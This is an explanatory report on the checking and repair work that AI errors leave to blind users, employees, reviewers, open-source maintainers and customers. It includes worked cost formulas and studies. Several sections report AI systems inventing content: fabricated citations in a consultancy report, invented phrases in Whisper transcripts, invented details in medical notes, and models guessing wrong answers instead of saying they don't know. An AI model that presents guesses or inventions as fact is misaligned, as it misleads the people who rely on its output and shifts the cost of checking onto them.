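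Participants disagreed about whether apps should show a confidence score. Some wanted a figure such as 80%, so that if it was low they would know at once to find a person to read the document. Others said a score would slow them down, or doubted one that comes from the same system as the error.

Deaf people face the same problem with captions and sound-recognition apps. Alharbi and colleagues cite research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked hearing people they trusted whether a sound-recognition alert was false.

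Some blind people also get more errors than others. A participant who tried to read Korean with two of the apps got nothing usable, and one whose first language is Khmer found little support for it. Seeing AI labelled the traditional Cambodian dancer on a participant's T-shirt as an animal. Another participant spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a drink from a Mexican grocery, and the app could not identify the drink.

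### When a wrong answer costs more

Alharbi and colleagues cite an earlier study of indoor navigation in which blind people accepted low-risk errors but rejected those that could bring social stigma, such as a misread bathroom sign. A blind person who is told the wrong shirt colour can ask someone later and change, but learning that a tool misread a bathroom sign after walking in doesn't undo the embarrassment.

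Misreading medicine labels is worse, because the harm is physical and the user may never notice the error. The labels are also hard to photograph. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study explained that a prescription bottle is round, so the text runs out of the frame and the user has to keep turning the bottle. Hong and Kacorri's participants said they cared most about errors in bills, money, expiry dates and other important numbers. One pointed out that a misread expiry date could make her sick.

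The consequences of an error affect how much a tool helps, even when the software performs equally well on every task. Suppose an app misreads 30% of items and the user catches half of those errors, leaving 15% uncaught. If the user loses 5 minutes to a wrong colour, the expected loss is 0.75 minutes per reading. If a misread label leads to an eight-hour day in bed, the expected loss is 72 minutes. The harm from a dangerous dose can't be measured in minutes at all. People respond by checking more or by not using the tool. Several participants go to a sighted person when accuracy matters, so the tool saves them least on the tasks where they most need the answer.

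Errors can also be more common where the stakes are high. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI scribes for nurses, *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four speech recognition systems on home-care visits, and all four did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones. The differences were largest in emotional and social language, which nurses rely on when they assess a patient. A patient can't correct a transcript that only the nurse sees. *TRIDENT* draws on research into callers who fall back on dialect under stress, which would mean that recognition gets worse just when mistakes are most dangerous.

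### How the disadvantages multiply

The 20-minute task from the first worked example, where p was 30%, d was 80% and V was 6 minutes, shows how the disadvantages combine. Suppose the user also relies on the result, as with a letter read aloud by an app, and so bears the leftover harm. The disadvantages in the table are illustrative, although the 50% catch rate is close to what Hong and Kacorri measured.

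| User's situation | Minutes spent | Leftover harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.4 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Twice as many errors (p = 60%) | 12.8 | 7.2 | 20.0 |
| Catches half the errors (d = 50%) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 18.5 |
| Checking takes twice as long (V = 12) | 16.4 | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 17.0 | 18.0 | 35.0 |

Leftover harm is five times as high in the last row because twice as many errors occur and two and a half times the share of them gets through. The disadvantages add 6, 4.5 and 6 minutes when each occurs alone, a total of 16.5, but they add 21 minutes when they occur together.

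The user who catches fewer errors spends less time than the user in the original example, since nobody repairs an error they haven't found.

On these numbers, a person with all three disadvantages should do the task by hand. But a blind person often can't read the letter without help and may have to wait for somebody to read it. If that takes 45 minutes, the tool still saves 10 minutes, more than the 6 it saves the user in the original example. So a blind user can save more time with an app than a sighted user, while also doing more correction work and bearing five times the leftover harm.

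Automated apps can save people time and also let them avoid relying on sighted help. Most of Hong and Kacorri's participants preferred to review their photos without sighted help, and only three of the 12 asked people nearby. A helper may see private documents, and apps that connect users to a human can be slow or expensive. Alharbi and colleagues' participants all used automated tools daily or weekly, even though they knew the results were often wrong. Both studies recruited people who still use automated apps, so they leave out anyone who stopped because the apps weren't worth the trouble.

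### Misfitting and invisible work

The extra correction work can be described as a mismatch between the user and the tool, rather than as a result of the user's disability or accent. The disability-studies scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson uses "misfitting" for a mismatch between a body and its surroundings. A wheelchair user fits a building with a lift and misfits one with only stairs, although the person is the same.

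Alharbi and colleagues apply the idea to cameras. Developers have mostly trained image software on photos taken by sighted people, and it is less accurate on photos taken by blind people. To help users aim, Seeing AI announces which edges of a page are in view, but the user still has to work out which way to move the phone and how far. Participants preferred human agents' instructions, such as "closer" or "more to the left", and suggested that an app could tell them to rotate a bottle. Better guidance would reduce the errors without requiring blind people to become better photographers.

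The results for Jamaican Patois support this view, since the error rate fell by two-thirds when the software changed and the dialect did not. The results for impaired speech show its limits. Even after training on about 950 hours of recordings, the software Nguyen and colleagues tested got nearly a third of the characters wrong for the hardest-to-recognise speakers.

Until the tools fit better, users have to do the extra work themselves. In a 2015 study of blind employees in five workplaces, Branham and Kane used the phrase "the invisible work of accessibility" for the effort that blind people put into making a workplace usable. This includes working out which tools are adequate and negotiating with sighted colleagues, who seldom notice the effort. Checking an app's output and speaking to a phone in an accent that isn't your own are the same kind of work.

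Requests for feedback add to the correction work. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants described having to find the feedback form and fetch a keyboard, because dictation would get the message wrong. The participant preferred paid interviews or surveys, and asked developers to "pay me well to sit down and honestly give my time and energy".

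## How much correction work does AI leave in workplaces, and who does it?

Employees usually correct AI output on paid time, so an employer could add up the hours and count them as part of the tool's cost. The most reliable figures come from software teams, whose systems record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when. For other office work, nearly all the figures are workers' own estimates, collected by companies with a commercial interest in the results.

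### Timing the programmers

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran an experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

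The researchers also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 11 of those 119 minutes (9%), and waiting for the AI took about 5. Correction work therefore explains only part of the loss. Programmers also spent time writing prompts, and the recordings showed somewhat more idle time.

The programmers seem to have passed little of the correction work on to others. The projects had strict standards, the submitted code was of similar quality with and without AI, and programmers spent about as long either way on the changes that reviewers asked for. However, the trial did not measure how much time reviewers spent.

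The result applies to early-2025 tools and to programmers who knew their code so well that AI had little to add. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

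METR calls these data unreliable and thinks the real gain is larger. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. By early 2026, AI was probably no longer slowing these programmers down as it had in 2025, but METR's update gives only total times, so we can't tell from it whether the correction work shrank.

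### When everyone writes more code

A trial of individuals can't show what happens to colleagues when a whole company speeds up. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

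Output per person roughly doubled by the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

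| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | about 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount of code that no human reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers checked much of that code, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

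If the unreviewed code had been much worse, the company would probably have had to undo more of it. Instead, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the company had been reviewing more than it needed to. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, these measures miss defects that surface later and code that is hard to maintain, which a future colleague would have to correct.

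Reviewers also seem to have spent longer on the AI-written code that did reach them. After adjusting for size, author and month, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer between first human review and merging, and received about 9% more human comments. These increases are the best estimate here of the extra checking work passed to colleagues, although the company's labels may reflect other differences. Not all review is correction work, since colleagues reviewed one another's code before AI wrote any of it.

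Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further, to finished software. They compared more than 100,000 programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. Programmers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. New apps also multiplied in some app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

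Demirer and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people still have to review the code and launch the software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that if AI output became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms would use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of human work. On that estimate, even unlimited free code would raise finished output by only a limited amount.

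The gap between 180% and 30% doesn't measure the correction work, because nobody timed the human steps and some of the extra commits may never have been worth releasing. The study used internal Microsoft data, and research centres at Wharton and in Chicago paid for part of it.

### What workers say about their own hours

Two large surveys cover office work more broadly. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports on a survey of 6,000 people in the US, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours on "botsitting", Glean's term for the work of making AI usable. Workday (2026) surveyed 3,200 AI users at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million and reported that rework consumed nearly 40% of the time saved. *Stop Chasing AI Speed*, a later article by Pavese, a Workday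 psychologist, puts the share at about 37%.

| Survey | What the company behind it sells | Reported saving | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | AI assistants connected to a company's own data | 11 hours a week | 6.4 hours a week |
| Workday | software for personnel and finance departments | 1 to 7 hours a week, for 85% of workers | 37% of the time saved |

Both companies have an interest in the answer. Glean blames the lost time on AI that lacks context about the business, which its product supplies. Workday blames "generic tools" and says its own approach spares customers from checking every answer.

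Glean's 6.4 hours also include some work that isn't correction. According to *The hidden work of making AI usable*, people spent 2.3 hours a week supplying context, such as which of several forecasts was final. This is set-up time, the S in the formula for counting minutes, and people would have to do it even if the AI made no errors. They spent 2.2 hours supervising the output and 1.7 hours debugging, so correction work came to about 3.9 hours a week.

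Glean subtracts its 6.4 hours from the 11 that workers say AI saves, which leaves 4.6. Subtracting only the 3.9 hours of correction work leaves 7.1. But workers may have already allowed for checking time when they reported saving 11 hours, in which case nothing needs subtracting. The average worker still saves time under all three readings, and also under Workday's finding, which leaves 6.3 of every 10 hours saved. Workday also reports that only 14% of employees consistently get clear, positive results from AI. Both the average gain and the 14% figure can be right if a few people gain a lot, or if people save time without producing better work.

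METR's trial gives reason to doubt all of these estimates, because its programmers got even the direction of the effect wrong after using the tools for months. When METR (2026) introduced its own survey in May, it called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence and said that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. People may be better at reporting whether they did any checking than how long it took.

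The surveys also suggest that the time savings are uneven. Among 8,989 regular AI users surveyed by the consultancy BCG (2026), 60% of leaders said they saved at least eight hours a week, compared with 42% of frontline office staff. One possible reason is that leaders hand their drafts to others to check, though they may also do more of the writing and summarising that AI does quickly.

Workday says that younger employees bear the biggest burden, because people aged 25 to 34 make up 46% of those with the most rework. But its announcement does not give that age group's share of everyone surveyed. If that share was also 46%, people in the group would be no more likely than other respondents to have the most rework.

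### Work passed to colleagues

In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University gave the name "workslop" to AI output that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. In a passage of their *Harvard Business Review* article quoted by Willison (2025), they write that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", who has to interpret, correct or redo the work.

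BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% of 1,150 US desk workers surveyed said they had received workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, in the previous month. Each case took the recipient an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. At that rate, a company of 10,000 people with 40% affected would lose about $9 million a year (4,000 × $186 × 12).

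That figure counts the full two hours as a cost of AI, although poor work from colleagues has always taken time to fix. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that recipients spent about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender had not used AI. If the cost falls in proportion, the extra is about $32 a month for each affected employee and about $1.5 million a year for the company, a sixth of the headline figure. Both time estimates are recipients' guesses, and for the 20 minutes they had to imagine how the same piece of work would have looked without AI.

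BetterUp says its $9 million estimate is a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships. About half of recipients thought less of the sender's ability and reliability, and 32% did not want to work with that person again. BetterUp sells training in teamwork, and the remedies it proposes are team trust and employees' confidence in using AI.

Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, reports that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues of the same rank. Of the respondents, 18% received it from people they managed, and 16% from managers or others above them. Managers can send a poor draft back, but an employee who gets a muddled AI-written brief from a manager has less choice about fixing it.

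The share of people who admit to sending low-quality AI work depends on the question. BetterUp says 53% do so at least some of the time, while Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that 18% of AI users admitted sending low-quality AI content. In Glean's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they pass on output they believe is wrong.

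*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same complaint at Microsoft. In a survey of 1,534 employees about the qualities they want in human and AI co-workers, 187 respondents said AI moved work to whoever received the result. The study covers only one company, which sells AI tools and whose staff use them routinely, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

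Work would be easier to check if recipients knew which parts came from AI. But Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed their AI use lost others' trust and seemed less competent. Senders therefore have a reason to hide their AI use, and 32% of the workers in Glean's survey said they do.

Colleagues can also end up finishing work that the sender cannot. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found engineers helping co-workers whose AI-generated software was incomplete. This takes time from the people best able to repair the software, who are usually also the highest paid.

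### Strangers' reports to open-source maintainers

Anyone can send work to an open-source project, and its maintainers can't manage the senders as an employer would. The clearest record comes from curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Companies that buy support contracts pay for its founder, Daniel Stenberg, to work on it full time.

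From 2019, the curl project paid people who reported security flaws, spending just over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports described real flaws in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as the team received many AI-written reports of imaginary ones. The team had to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

False reports took more work to dismiss as they came to look more polished. Stenberg had already warned in January 2024, according to ITPro, that reports take longer to research and discard when they "are made to look better". A sender could produce one in minutes and might win a reward, while the maintainers had to investigate every claim in case it was true.

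Stenberg tried several ways to make senders check their own reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, he first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough, and curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It seems curl was affected more than most projects. Comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful rise in reports over the same year.

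By spring 2026, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*, the reports were better than ever, and more than one arrived each day, twice the rate of 2025. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Much of this work is no longer strictly correction work, because the flaws are real and are in curl itself. Everyone who uses the software benefits from the repairs, but a small team has to make them. Stenberg already worked 50-hour weeks plus late nights, and he was now working more than ever and considering cutting his hours. He asked the companies that build products on curl to pay for more programmers, though he did not expect them to.

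### Teachers, clients and paid cleaners

Teachers often have to correct AI output themselves because they know what their class needs. Neil Selwyn and colleagues interviewed 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia for a 2025 paper on generative AI in schools. The teachers described reviewing and repairing the tools' output, and sometimes reworking it completely, because it fell short of what they considered good teaching. Because of these repairs, a quick draft may save a teacher little time, but the interviews don't measure how many hours the repairs took.

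Errors in work for clients can reach people outside the organisation that made them. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. After the government published it, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said its substance and recommendations had not changed.

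The refund compensated the client, which had paid for checked work and not received it. Rudge, who had no part in the contract, did the checking that the consultancy and the department had missed. Readers without his knowledge of the field would probably have thought the references were genuine.

Some organisations hire people to repair AI output. Nolan mentions freelancers who fix AI-written copy, code and images, often at premium rates. A copywriter in Arizona told the BBC in 2025 that she had spent about 20 hours rewriting a hospitality company's AI-written web text at $100 an hour. But NBC News reported the same year that such jobs tend to pay less than freelancers' usual work. Both can happen, since a client with an urgent problem may pay extra, while one who thinks the draft is nearly finished may expect a discount. Interviews with a few freelancers can't establish a typical rate.

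Paid clean-up is unusual because the organisation that chose the tool gets an invoice for it. A manager can compare that $2,000 with what a writer would have charged to produce the copy from scratch, but has no bill to compare when a salaried colleague makes the same repairs.

### Does the employer or the employee pay?

An employer loses money when staff spend working hours on correction, and employees lose free time if they do it on top of their other work. There is little evidence on which happens. At the company that He and colleagues studied, programmers who used AI worked on about one more day a month (15.2 instead of 14.1), and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The study did not separate checking from writing, so the extra time could have gone to either. In Workday's survey, 32% of companies used the time saved to increase workloads, which would leave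 employees to fit checking into a fuller day.

More importantly, no survey here follows one piece of work from the person who saved time on it to the person who received it. Glean and Workday asked people about the hours they saved, and BetterUp asked people about the hours they lost to others' output. Combining the two would require knowing how much time each sender saved. If a sender saves an hour by passing on an unchecked report and the recipient loses the extra 20 minutes that Liebscher describes, the company gains 40 minutes overall, but the recipient has 20 more minutes of work.

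## Does the burden disappear as systems become more accurate?

Much of the workplace evidence describes tools from 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Greater accuracy alone would not end correction work, because only the repair term in the formula for counting minutes, p × d × R, shrinks with the error rate p. The checking time V falls only if people check less or checking becomes quicker.

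### The case that it does

Some automation already needs no correction. Hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator's arithmetic or Word's change of "teh" to "the". Once errors are rare enough, people can reasonably stop checking, and V falls to zero.

AI error rates can fall quickly. Most of the security reports that strangers sent to the curl project in 2025 were worthless, but by the following spring the reports were better than ever. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed 92% of the time when it didn't know the answer to a factual question. That rate fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which also answered slightly more questions correctly.

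Repairs may also be getting easier, because a user who spots a mistake can often tell the model to fix it. *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article by Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh that the Kansas Press Association republished, cites research on this. People are less likely to fix a mistake they have found when the fix takes more work, so easier repairs should reduce leftover errors as well as repair time.

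Software can also do some of the checking. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. In SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, the errors come from caseworkers and applicants. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, is 6% or more. An experienced reviewer can correct a decision before the money goes out, but states don't have enough staff to review everything.

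The simulation compares two ways of directing reviewers. A statistical risk score picks out the cases most likely to contain an error, which the reviewer then has to search. An AI system would read every case file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. In the median jurisdiction, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review guided by both. Using both brought error rates below 6% in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions with high rates, while AI flags alone did so in 19.

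No AI system read any case files for this study. Chohlas-Wood started from errors that auditors had recorded, assumed that AI would flag 80% of those visible in the paperwork, and added false flags until they made up a fifth of all flags. He assumed that a reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors, but spends 10 minutes searching one part of a file and succeeds half the time. Reviewers would then correct one error for every 7.8 minutes spent on flags (5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8)), while searching would take 20 minutes per success even if every part they searched contained an error. The size of the saving therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, although the combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time.

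People still check every flag in this design, and software that reads the paperwork can't detect income that an applicant never reported. That is why flags alone left Massachusetts above the threshold. As Chohlas-Wood points out, wrong flags could also delay payments or lead to requests for more documents, which would shift some of the correction work to people waiting for food aid. The simulation does not measure these effects.

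### Why checking can outlast the errors

In the 20-minute example, a perfect tool would remove the repairs and the leftover harm, but the user would still spend 6 minutes checking until they had good reason to believe it was perfect.

Responsibility can keep people checking even as systems become more accurate. Feigh cites the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described a double bind in which the automation makes the decisions in practice but the person remains responsible for the result. It is also hard to know when to stop checking. A writer can usually tell when a draft is good enough, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Feigh concedes that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax". METR's 2025 trial with programmers, which she cites, is weak evidence for one because correction work explained only part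 of their slowdown.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves a person to monitor it, which people do badly when little goes wrong. Information Age's *AI's dirty secret that no one is talking about* draws on her paper to argue that automation can reduce physical effort while increasing mental effort.

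A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which Feigh cites, tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searching images for an object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the formula, d fell from 93% to 70%. The size of the drop may differ for people reading reports, but airport security screeners face the same problem with unusual threats.

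People also come to trust a system that is usually right, and may follow it even when their own evidence points the other way, which psychologists call automation bias. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion piece written with the help of chatbots, that greater reliability can make the problem worse. Stein gives the example of doctors who changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after consulting software, but names no particular studies. Feigh cites a study from about two decades ago in which people working with automated decision systems became less vigilant.

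The remaining errors may also be the hardest to see. If better software removes the absurd errors first, as it may in captions, a larger share of the rest will look right. Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice because, as Feigh reports, people find text more credible when it is easy to read.

Speech recognition provides an early example. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Invented text was more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. An older recogniser would more likely have produced garbled words, which a reader would question. The 1% figure is for software from 2023, but the 2026 audit of AI scribes also found invented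 details in medical notes.

Finally, when output is easier to produce, there is more of it to check. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, write that a report's author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed the shares. Someone can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and a specialist then spends hours reading and correcting it. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". The 80% and 20% figures come from an industry panel, not from measurements. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes an MIT study that reached a similar conclusion, that AI produces more than people can reasonably check and that the gap is growing. According to the study, AI is also taking over the entry-level work through which people learn to check.

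### A tool that is ten times more accurate

Suppose a worker does 10 of the 20-minute tasks each week with the original tool. A new version cuts the error rate from 30% to 3%. Because errors are now rare and look right, the worker catches only 40% of them instead of 80%, a steeper drop than in Wolfe's experiment. The new version is also so convenient that the worker does 50 tasks a week. Checking a task still takes 6 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and each missed error takes up 60 minutes of somebody else's time.

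| Minutes per week | Old tool, 10 tasks | New tool, 50 tasks, all checked | New tool, 50 tasks, none checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 60 | 300 | 0 |
| Repair | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Leftover harm to others | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Total | 120 | 360 | 90 |

If the worker checks everything, the total triples, even though the tool makes a tenth as many errors per task. Most of the increase comes from the growth in the number of tasks. With 10 tasks a week, the total would fall 40%, to 72 minutes. The decline in d, the share of errors the worker catches, mainly affects other people. If the worker still caught 80% of the errors, the leftover harm in the middle column would be 18 minutes instead of 54.

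The new tool can still be worth using even though the total is larger. Each task now takes 9.2 minutes, including set-up and leftover harm, compared with 14 before. If the 40 extra tasks would otherwise have taken 20 minutes each by hand, the tool saves nine hours a week across everyone involved, up from one. If they are reports nobody would have written by hand, each is worth producing only if it is worth at least 9.2 minutes to somebody, and some won't be.

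In the last column, the worker trusts the tool and does no correction work. The total falls to 90 minutes, less than with the old tool, but all of it is now harm to the people who rely on the output. They bear two and a half times as much as before, when the harm was 36 minutes.

### When is it rational to stop checking?

A check pays for itself when it prevents more harm than it costs. Each error it catches costs R minutes to repair instead of H minutes downstream, so checking saves time overall if:

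V < p × d × (H − R)

With the old tool, checking an output saves an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 50 = 12 minutes, so a 6-minute check is well worth doing. With the new tool, it saves only 0.03 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.6 minutes, so checking every output wastes time. For a worker who catches 80% of errors, the 6-minute check breaks even at an error rate of 15%.

Checking is worthwhile at lower error rates when each mistake does more harm. If a leftover error loses somebody an eight-hour day, an attentive worker breaks even at an error rate of about 1.6%, and so should still check a tool that is wrong 3% of the time. But a worker who catches only 40% of that tool's errors would prevent just 5.6 minutes of harm with each 6-minute check. When errors are rare, checking can therefore be a poor use of time even if a mistake is serious, and it then makes more sense to improve the check than to tell people to be careful.

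The rule also assumes that the person checking cares about all of H, but the analyst who finished a brief in six minutes had little reason to. So a worker's decision to stop checking is poor evidence that the tool has become reliable enough. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Some of them were surely right to, for example when they asked for gift ideas, but the percentage doesn't separate those cases from careless ones.

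Even a conscientious user has to know p, which varies by task and version. Feigh cites research in which people tended to judge an AI system as either capable or incapable, which would lead them to check too much on some tasks and too little on others. Updates can also make a tool worse at a particular job. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it was more likely to omit key facts. A user who had stopped checking would not easily notice such a decline.

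Spot checks that take half an hour a week are enough to reveal a serious decline in accuracy. Someone who checks five of the 50 weekly outputs and catches 40% of the errors in them will find an error about every 17 weeks if the error rate is 3%, and about every 12 days if it jumps back to 30%.

### Letting software choose what people check

A second AI system could make this selection less random. Suppose it screens the 50 outputs, flags 80% of those with an error and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The worker then checks between three and four flagged outputs, a third of which contain an error. Errors are about as common among these as they were among the old tool's outputs, so the worker might catch 80% of them again. Checking would take 22 minutes a week, repairs 10, and leftover harm would be 32, for a total of 64. Both the worker and the people downstream would be better off than with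 the old tool, even though the worker does five times as many tasks.

This is the best argument that the burden can shrink, but it depends on the second system catching the first one's errors. Two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If the second system flagged only 30% of the faulty outputs, the total would be 89 minutes, about the same as with no checking. The second system's instructions matter too, as the audit of AI scribes showed.

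At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers took over some of the checking from people, and reversed changes did not increase. But a checker that explains its reasoning may help least where people most need it. In a study that Feigh cites, AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

### Models that admit they don't know

A model can also show users where to look by declining to answer. A blank or an "I don't know" takes almost no time to check, while a confident guess looks like every other answer, so the user has to check all of them to find the guess.

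Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to ordinary tests, which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones and so give developers reason to build models that attempt every question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the company's alternative, *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and a score that penalises wrong answers. The guessing rate is the share of the questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway, so a lower rate is better.

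The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions in November, according to Artificial Analysis. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions are difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

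A system that guesses less can also give fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on an earlier version of the test. Argon guessed on 15% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and GPT-6 Astra on 51%. The results per 100 questions are shown below, with partial answers counted as unanswered.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
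|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 63 | 50 |
| Answered wrongly | 18.9 | 7.5 |
| Not answered | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 23% | 13% |

A user who trusts every answer and looks up the questions left unanswered would have about 24 more lookups with Argon, but would accept about 11 fewer wrong answers. Argon is the better choice if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 2.2 lookups, or 11 minutes at five minutes each. Medical and legal questions would meet that threshold much more easily than trivia.

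Guessing also does not reliably decline as models improve. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but its guessing rate was also higher. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the company's overall index, but its guessing rate on the revised test was 59%, up from 50%. Developers evidently have some choice about how readily their models guess, and that choice affects how much checking they leave to users.

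If the AI scribe that recorded an aspirin allergy had instead marked the patient's answer as inaudible, the doctor could have taken a few seconds to ask again.

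## Why does the cost so often fall on users?

When a developer lets its model guess, users are left to check the answers, and the developer doesn't pay for their time. Companies that give customers a tool for work that staff used to do don't pay for the customers' time either. They compare the price of the software with the wages it saves and leave that time out.

### A wage saved, and minutes that nobody bills

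Suppose a travel company's staff spend 20 paid minutes of each booking on the task from the earlier example. The company gives customers the tool to do the task themselves and stops paying staff for those 20 minutes. On 30,000 bookings a year, it saves 10,000 hours of wages, which its managers can see in the payroll. Customers together lose 7,000 hours to setting up the tool, checking its work, making repairs and dealing with leftover errors, but that is only 14 minutes per booking, which is hardly worth complaining about.

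National statistics then count the saving and miss the cost, because labor productivity is output divided by paid hours.

| Who does the 20-minute task | Paid minutes per booking | Customer's minutes | Bookings per paid hour | Bookings per hour of anyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Customer, 6 minutes of checking | 40 | 14 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Customer, 15 minutes of checking | 40 | 23 | 1.50 | 0.95 |

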